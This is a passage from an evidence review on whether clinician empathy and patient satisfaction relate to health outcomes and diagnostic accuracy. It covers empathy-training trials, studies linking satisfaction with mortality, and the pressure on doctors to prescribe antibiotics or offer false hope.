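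The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in favor of a better relationship (p = .02). If one patient were picked at random from each group, the patient whose clinician had the training would have the better result about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a ten-point pain scale, the effect is about a quarter of a point, if scores vary as much as they did among the patients Bishop and colleagues studied.

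Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's standardized effect on heart attacks is even smaller, at 0.06. This comparison makes empathy look more effective than it is, because standardized differences are small whenever the event is rare, even if the treatment works very well. Cutting a 2% risk of a heart attack to 1% prevents half of all cases, yet it is a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations. Reducing pain by a quarter of a point is a much more modest benefit.

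It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to empathy. In eight of the 13 trials, the trained group also got something else, such as leaflets for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors. Only the other five tested the relationship alone. In one trial, clinicians in the comparison group were told to be less empathic than usual, and in another they were told to be controlling. If patients did worse in those groups, that may show that coldness is harmful without showing that extra warmth helps.

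A 2018 review led by Jeremy Howick looked more specifically at empathy, covering seven trials on chronic pain, anxiety, distress in cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction with a consultation. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, a later analysis of what the clinicians had learned, the average benefit was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). With a benefit of that size, a patient in the empathy group has about a 55% chance of a better result than a patient in the control group. On a pain scale, it is a difference of about 0.4 points. Licciardone and colleagues describe the review's evidence as low-quality and note that none of the trials followed patients for more than three weeks.

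More recent reviews don't change this much. Bishop and colleagues cite a 2024 review of randomized trials by Keshtkar and others as evidence that empathy training makes patients more satisfied. They also cite a 2024 umbrella review (a review of reviews) by Byrne and others as evidence that larger and better trials are needed. Many of the trials measured satisfaction or the clinicians' own views and did not measure health.

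### The EMPathicO trial

Bishop and colleagues ran a larger trial in England and Wales, called Talking in Primary Care. They randomly assigned 53 general practices either to carry on as usual or to take EMPathicO, a short online course in empathy and "realistic optimism", which means telling patients, where the facts allow, that a treatment is likely to help. The trial included 233 doctors, nurses, physiotherapists and other practitioners, and 1,682 patients, about half of whom came about muscle or joint pain. Patients didn't know that any practitioner had taken a course, and practitioners didn't know which of their patients were in the trial.

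The course had no measurable effect on patients' health. Over six months, patients with pain whose practices had taken the course reported 0.06 points more pain than patients at the other practices (97.5% confidence interval, 0.19 points less to 0.31 points more). The interval excludes even the small benefits found in the pooled trials. The two groups also felt equally able to cope with their illness and were equally satisfied.

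This is not strong evidence that empathy doesn't help, because the patients didn't find the trained practitioners any more empathetic. Among patients with pain, the average CARE score was 39.2 out of 50 in the trained practices and 39.6 in the others. Nearly everyone assigned to the course had completed it. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence in their ability to convey empathy was 0.78 points higher than in the untrained practices after eight weeks, and 0.63 points higher after 34 weeks.

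The trial tested a course, which changed how empathetic practitioners felt they were but not what patients noticed. Bishop and colleagues consider several explanations, including that practitioners who volunteer for such a trial may already communicate well. An earlier version of the training, which did raise satisfaction, had practitioners film and review their consultations. In the new trial this was optional, and only three practitioners did it. The average practitioner spent 81 minutes on the course, and it would be a little surprising if such a short course changed habits built up over ten years of practice.

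The researchers still describe the course as probably cost-effective, with a 97% probability for patients with pain. But the course cost only £0.42 per patient, so almost any difference in its favor would make it look worthwhile. The trained group had slightly better quality of life and slightly lower health costs, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Chance seems the likelier explanation because patients perceived no difference in empathy or optimism.

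### Did anyone count missed diagnoses?

Kelley and colleagues pooled 13 trials, none of which measured whether the diagnosis was right. The closest is a Dutch trial on chest infections, from research on communication training that cuts antibiotic use. The trial counted how many patients came back. A patient with undiagnosed pneumonia would probably return, but so would many others. Howick's seven trials measured pain, distress and satisfaction, which don't show whether a doctor missed something.

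The EMPathicO trial looked for harm. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Talking in Primary Care* (2022), lists patient-reported adverse events at one, three and six months among the planned outcomes. Among patients with pain, 3.3% in the trained practices had a serious adverse event, compared with 3.4% in the others. For the remaining patients, the figures were 3.5% and 4.2%. Bishop and colleagues conclude that the course is safe, although the confidence interval for patients with pain runs from less than half the odds of a serious event to twice the odds.

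The researchers didn't measure missed diagnoses, which would have been worth recording because the course taught optimism as well as empathy. Most back pain is harmless, but occasionally the cause is cancer. If a doctor has missed the cancer, a warm and confident promise that exercise will help could make the patient wait longer before coming back. The trial data would include such a case only if the patient reported a serious event within six months. The researchers judged all the serious events to be unrelated to the course, but it isn't clear that anyone could recognize a delayed diagnosis from a patient's questionnaire.

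Detecting such a harm would take a bigger trial than EMPathicO, which had about 840 patients in each arm. Suppose doctors normally miss a diagnosis in 5% of consultations, and training raises this to 7%. Researchers would need about 2,200 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more to account for similarities between patients of the same practice. Measuring missed diagnoses needn't add much work per patient, since a doctor who didn't know which practices had taken the course could check the records after six months to see whether the original diagnosis still stood.

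## Patient satisfaction scores, quality of care and mortality

Satisfaction surveys cover many more patients than any trial of empathy training. If kindness made doctors less accurate, patients who think highly of their doctors might fare worse than others. A large US study in 2012 found that more satisfied patients were more likely to die, and critics of satisfaction surveys often cite it. Studies of hospitals have mostly found lower mortality where patients were more satisfied. Neither the 2012 study nor the hospital studies measured diagnostic accuracy.

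### What patients can judge

RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014), a commentary by two researchers who have worked on the CAHPS surveys, defends the surveys by arguing that patients know better than anyone whether a doctor explained things clearly. It adds that the surveys contain no questions about technical quality.

A woman with a new headache can tell whether her doctor listened to her, but not whether he should have ordered a blood test for an inflamed artery. If he misses the disease, she may fill in the survey before anyone discovers the mistake and give the consultation top marks.

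*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2006 study by Chang and others in which vulnerable older patients' overall ratings of their care had no association with its technical quality. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study in Ghana, similarly found that patients' ratings of quality correlated −.10 with technical quality, while ratings by the facilities' staff correlated .46. The negative correlation is too small to matter much, but the contrast suggests that staff could see things that patients couldn't.

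*Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patient satisfaction at mental health trusts with an audit of the trusts' care. Satisfaction correlated .21 with the overall audit score, which could be chance, and .11 with the quality of drug treatment. Care planning was the only part of the audit that correlated significantly with satisfaction (.27). Patients know whether they have a care plan, but few can judge whether they are on the right drug. However, one significant result among several tests may also be chance.

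### Higher mortality among the most satisfied patients

Fenton and colleagues used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a nationally representative sample of Americans over two years. They studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the past year. They could also trace deaths up to the end of 2006 for 36,428 of these adults.

The researchers based their satisfaction score on five CAHPS questions. Four asked about listening, explaining, respect and time over the past 12 months, and the fifth asked people to rate all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers with equal weight and divided people into quarters by score. So most of what they call satisfaction is patient experience, which is fairly close to the empathy that patients notice. But the score covers every provider a person saw in a year, not one doctor.

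People answered these questions midway through their first year in the survey. The researchers measured hospital use and spending in the second year, and deaths over an average of 3.9 years. They adjusted for factors including age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care. The table compares the least satisfied quarter of respondents with the other three quarters.

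| Outcome, compared with the least satisfied quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 9% lower | 15% lower | 8% lower (16% lower to no difference) |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 7% higher | 4% higher | 12% higher (2% to 23%) |
| Total spending | 4.5% higher | 4.2% higher | 8.8% higher (1.6% to 16.6%) |
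| Spending on prescription drugs | 2.6% higher | 7.8% higher | 9.1% higher (2.3% to 16.4%) |
| Risk of death | 8% higher | 2% higher | 26% higher (5% to 53%) |

During follow-up, 1,396 people died, or about 10 per 1,000 each year. A 26% higher risk therefore means roughly 2.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people each year. Mortality in the two middle quarters was close to that in the least satisfied quarter, so it didn't rise steadily with satisfaction.

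Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may get more discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no benefit, perhaps because some doctors grant requests to keep patients happy. Such care can do harm, as when a false alarm on an unnecessary scan leads to an unnecessary operation.

This could happen, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the second year, about 10 more people per 1,000 went into hospital in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied one. For those admissions to cause the 2.3 extra deaths per 1,000, nearly one in four of the extra patients would have to die from being admitted. Drugs and outpatient procedures can kill people too, and both estimates are uncertain, so the true proportion may be lower. Still, 9% more spending seems unlikely to produce 26% more deaths.

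### Were the satisfied patients sicker?

Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) proposed several methodological explanations for the result in *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal. The most obvious is that seriously ill people get more attention. A woman with advanced heart failure sees her doctors often, and they may spend more time with her than with a healthy man with a sore knee. She may rate them higher for that reason, and she is also more likely to die.

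Fenton and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In their sample, 28% of the most satisfied people called their health excellent, compared with 16% of the least satisfied. They also repeated the analysis without people who were in poor health or had three or more chronic diseases. If those patients had produced the association, excluding them should have weakened it, but the difference in mortality rose from 26% to 44% (95% confidence interval 10% to 88%).

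They returned to this point in their reply to critics. According to *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Care*, a summary of the dispute, the reply excluded the sickest 5% of patients. The analysis in the original paper excluded 16%, reducing the sample from 36,428 to 30,674.

The reply is reasonable but isn't conclusive. The eight chronic diseases on the researchers' list were diabetes, high blood pressure, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, asthma, emphysema and arthritis. The list didn't include cancer, so a man with newly diagnosed lung cancer who rated his health as fair would have stayed in the analysis. The two estimates are also too imprecise to show that the association became stronger.

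Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same survey years in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated amenable deaths, which good medical care can prevent, from the rest. The association was significant only for non-amenable deaths.

This is weaker evidence against Fenton and colleagues than it sounds. In a presentation titled *Are Positive Experiences with Health Care Bad for Health?*, Hays (2015), one of the researchers, reported that the most satisfied quarter had 26% higher mortality from non-amenable causes and 23% higher mortality from amenable ones. The estimates are almost the same, and the second probably missed significance only because there were fewer amenable deaths. The figures therefore do not show that satisfaction is related to one kind of death and not the other.

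The similarity is still some evidence against harm from bad care. If satisfied patients were dying because their doctors neglected treatable disease, amenable deaths should have risen more than the others. A hidden difference in illness could raise both equally. But overtreatment could also hasten the death of someone with an incurable disease, so the comparison can't rule out overtreatment, the explanation Fenton and colleagues prefer.

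Xu and colleagues also looked at each survey question separately. People who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had 17% higher mortality than people who gave any lower answer (p = .03). None of the other four questions had a significant association. The question closest to empathy asked about careful listening, and people who answered "always" had 2% lower mortality. Doctors have good reason to spend longer with very sick patients, so the result for time fits the idea that illness explains the association. But if the five tests were independent, there would be nearly a one-in-four chance of at least one reaching significance by luck.

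Satisfaction also changes quickly. Hays reports that more than half of the people in the most satisfied quarter had moved to a lower one a year later, and that more than half of the deaths occurred more than two years after the survey. People in the top quarter both times had 9% higher mortality than those in the bottom quarter both times, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .54). This makes it harder to attribute the deaths to years of pleasant but harmful care. However, far fewer people were in the same quarter twice, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

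Hays and some of the other researchers on the reanalysis have worked on the CAHPS surveys, so they had a stake in defending them. Their statistical points don't depend on that, and anyone can check those points using public data.

### How adjusting for health can create an association

Some of the original researchers studied the question again with more data. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) covered 92,952 people from the same national survey between 2000 and 2015. It used the same five questions but counted only the 907 deaths that occurred within the two years each person spent in the survey, so the ratings were closer in time to the deaths.

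The researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics in three steps, adding more each time. When they adjusted only for demographic factors such as age, sex, income and insurance, the most satisfied quarter had 9% lower odds of death than the least satisfied, a difference that could easily be chance. When they added people's ratings of their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of death than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 25% to 98%). This result hardly changed when they added smoking, chronic conditions and use of health care, or when they also added cancer in a further analysis.

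Jerant and colleagues argue that these results count against the idea that satisfied patients are sicker. The association appeared only after adjustment for health. If satisfied patients were sicker, it should have been visible at first and then weakened as the adjustment improved. This answers the original objection well, and the cancer analysis addresses the most obvious gap in the 2012 study.

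But another possible explanation for the pattern is that some people are more positive about everything. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that patients may tend to be satisfied or dissatisfied whatever their doctors do. A cheerful person may also call her health good when she is seriously ill. If so, among people who say their health is good, the cheerful ones will be sicker on average than the gloomy ones.

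An invented example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose there are 1,000 cheerful people, who all give their doctors high ratings, and 1,000 gloomy people, who all give low ones. In each group, 200 people are ill, with a 5% risk of dying within two years, and 800 are well, with a 0.5% risk. Everyone receives the same quality of care. Half of the cheerful people who are ill say their health is good. All of the gloomy people who are ill, and a quarter of those who are well, say their health is poor.

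| Invented figures | Deaths among cheerful, satisfied people | Deaths among gloomy, dissatisfied people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |
| Those who say their health is good | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) |
| Those who say their health is poor | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 11 of 400 (2.8%) |

Overall, satisfied and dissatisfied people die at the same rate. But among people who rate their health the same, the satisfied ones die about twice as often. Adjusting for self-rated health creates an association between satisfaction and death even though neither affects the other.

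The published results can't show how much of the real association arises this way, because every model that adjusted for health included self-rated health. A better test would adjust for diagnoses and test results from medical records and leave out the self-ratings. The exclusion analysis by Fenton and colleagues has the same problem, since ill people who are cheerful would be less likely to be excluded.

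The size of the association is another reason for doubt. Hays objected that the 2012 result made good experiences look more dangerous than major chronic diseases. In the final model of the 2019 study, being in the most satisfied quarter was associated with 59% higher odds of death, and smoking with 79% higher odds. Having a pleasant doctor is surely not almost as dangerous as smoking. The amount of care people used didn't explain the association, although total visits, prescriptions and spending don't measure whether the care was appropriate.

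Jerant and colleagues found the association only in women. They hadn't predicted this and warn against making too much of it. One possible explanation they mention is that women use more health care and so are exposed to more unnecessary treatment. The finding could also be a chance result of testing many subgroups.

The association does not always appear in studies of people who share a disease. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* describes a lung cancer study in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients with better experiences of specialists had lower mortality. In *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality* (2023), a study of 5,135 older patients, experience was related to mortality only in some racial groups. These results may differ from those of national samples because patients with the same cancer vary less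 in how ill they are.

### Hospitals with better ratings

Hospital studies compare average ratings with average outcomes. In 2016, Wang and others published a comparison of 3,076 US hospitals in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered Medicare patients with heart attacks, pneumonia or heart failure, according to *CMS 5-star hospitals have lower mortality and readmission rates, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Wang (2018) explains in *Association Between the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Service Hospital Star Rating* that the hospitals' star ratings at the time depended only on patient experience.

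*What's in a Star Rating* reports that 9.8% of patients at five-star hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 11.2% at one-star hospitals, after adjustment for patients' and hospitals' characteristics. The rates for hospitals with two, three and four stars were 10.7%, 10.5% and 10.4%, so the ratings are of little use for telling these hospitals apart by mortality. Jha, a co-author, told The Hospitalist that patients who use the ratings are more likely to end up at a good hospital, but "I wouldn't use only the star rating to choose a hospital."

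Glickman and others had earlier compared the records of 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 US hospitals with satisfaction surveys from 3,562 cardiac admissions at the same hospitals in *Patient satisfaction and its relationship with clinical quality and inpatient mortality* (2010). Hospitals with more satisfied patients did better on 13 of 14 measures of recommended care. They also had lower inpatient mortality after adjusting for how closely they followed the guidelines (p = .025). Perhaps patients notice something the guidelines leave out, such as how fast nurses respond to a call for help.

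Surgical studies mostly find lower mortality at hospitals with more satisfied patients. In a study of 2,953 hospitals described by ECRI (2015), mortality was 3.1% in the quarter of hospitals with the most satisfied patients and 3.6% in the quarter with the least satisfied. Another study found lower mortality at highly rated hospitals but no difference in major complications or readmissions, according to The Hospitalist. In *The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality*, Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2010) found correlations from .15 to .63 between patients' overall ratings and technical quality at 927 hospitals.

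These studies suggest that hospitals can be good at both, but they don't show that kindness saves lives, because something else may improve both ratings and survival. *Changes in Patient Experiences of Hospital Care During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites research showing that nurse staffing is strongly associated with patients' ratings. A hospital with more nurses can answer calls sooner and will probably notice sooner when a patient is getting worse.

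Five-star hospitals also tend to offer fewer services. In *Comparison of Services Available in 5 Star and Non–5 Star Patient Experience Hospitals* (2019), 8% of the 119 five-star hospitals could treat blocked heart arteries with a catheter, compared with 54% of the others, and 24% had neurology services, compared with 70%. So many of their most difficult patients presumably go elsewhere. Wang and others adjusted for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and whether it had an intensive care unit, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* (2016). This should account for some of the difference in patients, but probably not all of it.

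We can't learn much about diagnostic accuracy from these results, because researchers chose the patients by the diagnosis on their records. If a hospital mistakes a patient's heart attack for indigestion and he dies after being sent home, his death won't count in its heart attack figures. A hospital that misses the hardest cases could even report a lower heart attack death rate.

### Reviews and a recent study

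Most published associations are positive. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with better health, safer care and closer adherence to treatment. It found only "some evidence" of a positive association with technical quality.

*Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that 77% of the review's results were positive, 22% showed no association and under 1% were negative. It describes these as percentages of the 55 studies, but a single study would be nearly 2%, so they must be percentages of individual associations. A study that tested many outcomes was therefore counted many times. Counting this way also gives weak and strong associations equal weight, and it can't correct a bias that most of the studies share.

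Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* covers 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023 and reaches a more cautious conclusion. It found positive links between patient experience and safety, but not in every study, and noted gaps in the evidence on primary care, where doctors make many first diagnoses.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared 2023 survey scores for 1,390 US hospitals with safety grades from the rating organization Leapfrog. Hospitals with better grades had higher scores on all ten survey measures. The average score for doctors' communication was 3.36 out of 5 at hospitals with an A and 2.42 at those with a D.

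Yet when Kang and colleagues put all ten measures into one model, each additional point for doctors' communication went with 25% lower odds of an A (95% confidence interval 3% to 41%), while each additional point for nurses' communication went with 54% higher odds. The result for doctors no longer compares hospitals that patients liked with hospitals that they didn't. It compares hospitals with different scores for doctors but the same scores for nurses, cleanliness and everything else. Few real hospitals differ in only one score, because the ten scores tend to rise and fall together.

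Kang and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as evidence that poor communication makes hospitals safer. The positive associations also need some caution because they are partly built in. Leapfrog has counted several of the same survey scores towards its grades.

### Patients, doctors and hospitals

The opposite results for patients and hospitals are less contradictory than they look, because a single rating and an average rating measure different things. Suppose 3% of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between hospitals, and the other 97% comes from patients' moods, expectations, illnesses and luck. We could then learn almost nothing about a hospital from one patient's rating. But if 300 patients rated each hospital, most of their personal differences would cancel out, and about 90% of the variation in the averages would come from differences between hospitals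 (0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97/300)).

The 2012 and 2019 studies used each person's rating to predict their own death, so anything unusual about the person could affect both. Jerant and colleagues note that most research on primary care finds that patients' characteristics affect satisfaction scores more than doctors' do. Hospital studies mostly avoid this problem, but hospitals differ in staffing, money and services, so neither kind of study isolates the effect of a doctor's manner.

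*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors instead. The researchers used Medicare claims to measure how often the patients of 100,743 primary care doctors and other clinicians received eight low-value services, such as prostate cancer tests for men of 75 or over and scans for uncomplicated headaches. The ratings came from a separate survey of the same clinicians' patients. Almost no patients were in both samples, so a patient who likes both doctors and tests couldn't create an association between ratings and low-value care.

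Patients of the clinicians who provided the least low-value care rated their personal doctor 9.471 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.470 for patients of those who provided the most. Only waiting times differed notably, and they were worse where patients received more low-value care. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that disorganized or overwhelmed practices may order needless tests in place of care that takes more time and thought.

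This counts against part of Fenton and colleagues' explanation. If needless care made patients happier, clinicians whose patients received more of it should have had better ratings. But the study didn't measure deaths, and patients may choose doctors whose habits suit them, so those who want every test and those who want none could both be satisfied.

The same design would work for diagnosis. Some of a doctor's patients could rate her manner while researchers checked her diagnoses of the others, so no patient's mood or illness could affect both measures.

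## What happens when doctors are under pressure to please

In most consultations, a doctor can be both kind and right. The two are most likely to conflict when the right answer is unwelcome, for example when a patient with a cold wants an antibiotic or a patient with incurable cancer hopes for a cure. In 2012, Fenton and colleagues linked higher patient satisfaction with higher mortality. They suspected that some doctors give in to patients to keep them happy, which AI researchers would call sycophancy.

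A doctor who gives in may still know the right answer. Suppose she tells a dying man that he may have a year, when two months is more realistic. She may believe it, perhaps because she has long known him and wants it to be true. Or she may expect him to die within two months but find it too hard to say so. He will plan badly in either case, but her judgment is wrong only if she believes what she told him. If she was softening the truth, she could still give a colleague the right estimate, so improving her judgment wouldn't help, though training in how to deliver bad news might.

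Most research on unwelcome answers is about treatment and prognosis, and only a few studies recorded diagnoses.

### Actors who asked for an antidepressant

For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester. Nearly every doctor saw one actor describing symptoms of major depression and one describing symptoms of adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event that usually passes. The actor asked for a particular brand of antidepressant in about a third of the visits, chosen at random, asked about medication without naming a brand in another third, and made no request in the rest. Doctors suspected an actor in 13% of visits.

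| What the actor asked for | Prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Prescribed an antidepressant for adjustment disorder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 21 points |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| A particular brand | 53% | 55% | −2 points |

Patients' requests for a drug increased prescribing both for those who probably needed one and for those who probably didn't. Critics of drug advertising therefore have a point when they say it leads to overprescribing, and so do defenders who say it gets ill people treated.

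The last column shows how well the doctors' prescribing distinguished the two conditions. It did so better when actors asked about medication in general than when they asked for nothing. When actors named a brand, doctors prescribed about equally often for both conditions. If an antidepressant is right for major depression and wrong for adjustment disorder, doctors made the right choice in 60.5% of visits with no request, 68.5% with a general request and 49% with a brand request. Each combination of condition and request had only about 50 visits, so the differences between either kind of request and no request might be due to chance. The difference between general and brand requests is probably real.

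This way of marking is harsh, because a doctor could reasonably refer a depressed patient to a specialist or ask her to come back soon. Kravitz and colleagues counted a drug, a referral or a follow-up within two weeks as minimally acceptable care. For the depressed patients, some pressure led to better care. Doctors offered minimally acceptable care to 98% of those who made a general request and 90% of those who named a brand, but only 56% of those who asked for nothing.

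One reason may be that the request helped doctors recognize the problem. NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute, reports that doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for depression in 88% of visits with a request and 65% without one. For adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) reports that general requests also led to a more thorough evaluation for depression and more questions about suicidal acts or impulses. Asking whether medication is needed may prompt the doctor to investigate more than asking for a brand does, because a patient who names a brand may seem to have already decided.

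So requests put pressure on doctors but also give them information, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. A doctor surely learns no more about how ill a patient is when the patient names a brand than when the patient asks about medication in general. Yet for adjustment disorder, doctors prescribed 55% of the time when the actor named a brand and 39% when the actor asked generally. That looks like giving in to pressure, although a difference of this size could be chance.

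### Antibiotics and patients' ratings

Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause most colds and coughs, so a doctor who refuses to prescribe them is usually right but may disappoint the patient.

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 US telemedicine visits for respiratory infections that are usually viral. The 85 doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of the visits, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* reports that 72% of patients who got no prescription gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got a drug other than an antibiotic. Patients who got an antibiotic had more than three times the odds of giving five stars, according to CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist*. If the comparison is with patients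 who got no prescription, that means about 89% of patients who got an antibiotic gave five stars.

Martinez told NPR that this "creates an incentive for physicians to do things that are not medically necessary". She is probably right, but the incentive is weaker than the odds suggest. Most of the gain came with a prescription of any kind, so a doctor could get nearly as many five-star ratings by prescribing a cough medicine.

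CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes the same association in more than 12,000 telemedicine visits for children with respiratory illnesses. Providers who prescribed an antibiotic were more than three times as likely to get five stars. But pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still received higher ratings. Parents may accept a refusal more readily from a children's specialist, or pediatricians may be better at explaining one.

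Ratings of whole practices differ less. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports that patients were less satisfied in practices that prescribed few antibiotics. Judging from figures for 7,800 general practices in England in 2012, a practice prescribing 25% fewer antibiotics than another would score only 0.5% to 1% lower on satisfaction. Because practices' scores are so close together, this would still move it down three to six places in a ranking of 100.

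### What doctors think patients want

Doctors respond to what they think a patient wants, and they can be wrong about that. Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of a GP’s perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, analysed nearly 5,000 consultations for respiratory infections in 18 European countries. Doctors thought the patient had requested antibiotics in 12% of consultations, ranging from 2% in Germany to 49% in Greece. The odds of a prescription were 4.35 times as high when the doctor perceived a request, after adjustment for country, how ill the patient seemed, fever, age and other factors.

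The association between perceived requests for antibiotics and prescriptions was strongest for flu-like illness, where antibiotics are least likely to help. For those patients, the odds of a prescription were about 14 times as high when the doctor perceived a request (95% confidence interval 5 to 35), and about 4 times as high when the patient had abnormal lung sounds. But the doctors reported both the request and the prescription, so a doctor who had just prescribed an antibiotic she wasn't sure about may have been more likely to remember that the patient wanted it.

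*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, also surveyed the patients. Those who hoped for an antibiotic had about 2.5 times the odds of getting one, but those who said they had asked for one were no more likely to get it. When the doctor thought the patient wanted an antibiotic, the odds were about 12 times as high.

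These doctors could refuse antibiotics without displeasing most patients. Overall, 95% of patients were satisfied with the consultation, and only those who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied without one. The doctors couldn't tell which patients were unhappy. They thought 93% were satisfied, and their guesses matched the patients' answers 89% of the time, about the same as the 88.7% expected from random guesses with the same overall percentages (0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07).

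Open disagreement may reduce patients' satisfaction more. In *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round*, a study of hospital patients, doctors had disagreed with 16.1% of the less satisfied patients and 6.6% of the others. The figures were similar when patients had disagreed with the doctor (14.6% vs. 6.6%). Disagreement may have upset these patients, but patients who were already unhappy may have been more likely to argue.

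How much a refusal bothers patients may depend on what they know. *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, a Turkish survey, asked people whether they would be pleased if their family doctor agreed to their request for antibiotics. People who disagreed had higher health literacy, meaning they were better at finding and using health information. This makes it more plausible that explaining viruses to patients makes a refusal welcome, but doesn't prove it.

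In a survey of GPs by the organisers of the Longitude Prize, a British science prize, 45% admitted prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection when they knew the drugs would be ineffective, and 44% said they had prescribed antibiotics to get a patient to leave the room. The first group had correctly diagnosed a virus, so they would have scored full marks on a test of diagnostic accuracy.

### Pay that depends on approval

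*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, which reports a survey of 1,050 US physicians, notes that satisfaction scores can affect a doctor's income and suggests that this may make doctors reluctant to refuse inappropriate requests. The worry is reasonable, but it is an argument rather than a survey finding.

Some payment schemes have created this incentive, including the US hospital payments and England's performance pay for GPs, which has at times included results from the national patient survey. But none of the studies of antibiotics and ratings changed how doctors were paid, so they show what a doctor could gain by giving in but not how many would do it for money.

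The telemedicine ratings give a rough idea of how much a doctor could raise her ratings by prescribing antibiotics. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients with colds and prescribes nothing, and 72% give her five stars. If antibiotics caused the higher ratings, giving them to half of these patients would raise her share to about 80%. A bonus for every five-star rating would reward that increase modestly. A bonus for the top-ranked doctors could reward it much more, because small differences decide the ranking when most doctors have similar scores.

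Ratings might also change behavior by showing doctors which patients were unhappy. The doctors in the cough study could hardly have learned to please patients by trial and error, since they couldn't tell when they had failed. A doctor who sees her ratings after every visit could find out within a few months that refusals lower them, but also that a better explanation raises them.

### Hope in incurable cancer

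Chemotherapy can lengthen the lives of people with metastatic lung or colorectal cancer by weeks or months, but it doesn't cure them. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks et al., 2012) surveyed 1,193 US patients who had chosen to have it. Four to seven months after the diagnosis, interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. The researchers counted only "not at all likely" as accurate. By that standard, 69% of patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer were wrong or unsure.

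Patients who rated their doctors' communication higher were more often wrong. The researchers scored communication from 0 to 100 using five questions on listening, explaining, giving as much information as the patient wanted, encouraging questions and showing respect.

| Communication score | Lung cancer: wrong or unsure about a cure | Colorectal cancer: wrong or unsure about a cure |
|---|---|---|
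| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, race and other factors, patients who gave a perfect score had 90% higher odds of answering inaccurately than those in the lowest group (95% confidence interval 33% to 172%). The results were similar when the researchers counted as wrong only the patients who thought a cure was "very likely".

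Weeks and colleagues conclude that patients see doctors as better communicators when the doctors convey a more optimistic view of chemotherapy, and they warn that honest oncologists may receive lower ratings. But they had no recordings of what the doctors said, and a hopeful patient might both overestimate the treatment and think well of the doctor. The association could also come from a single survey question, which asked whether patients had received as much information as they wanted. A patient who doesn't want to know the odds can answer yes if his doctor doesn't press the point.

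Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol replied in a letter that hopeful answers may express a positive attitude rather than what patients believe about their prognosis. Weeks and colleagues had acknowledged something similar. This could explain many of the wrong answers, but it would explain their link with communication ratings only if patients who feel they must sound positive about chemotherapy also feel they must sound positive about their doctor. That seems quite likely in a telephone interview about cancer.

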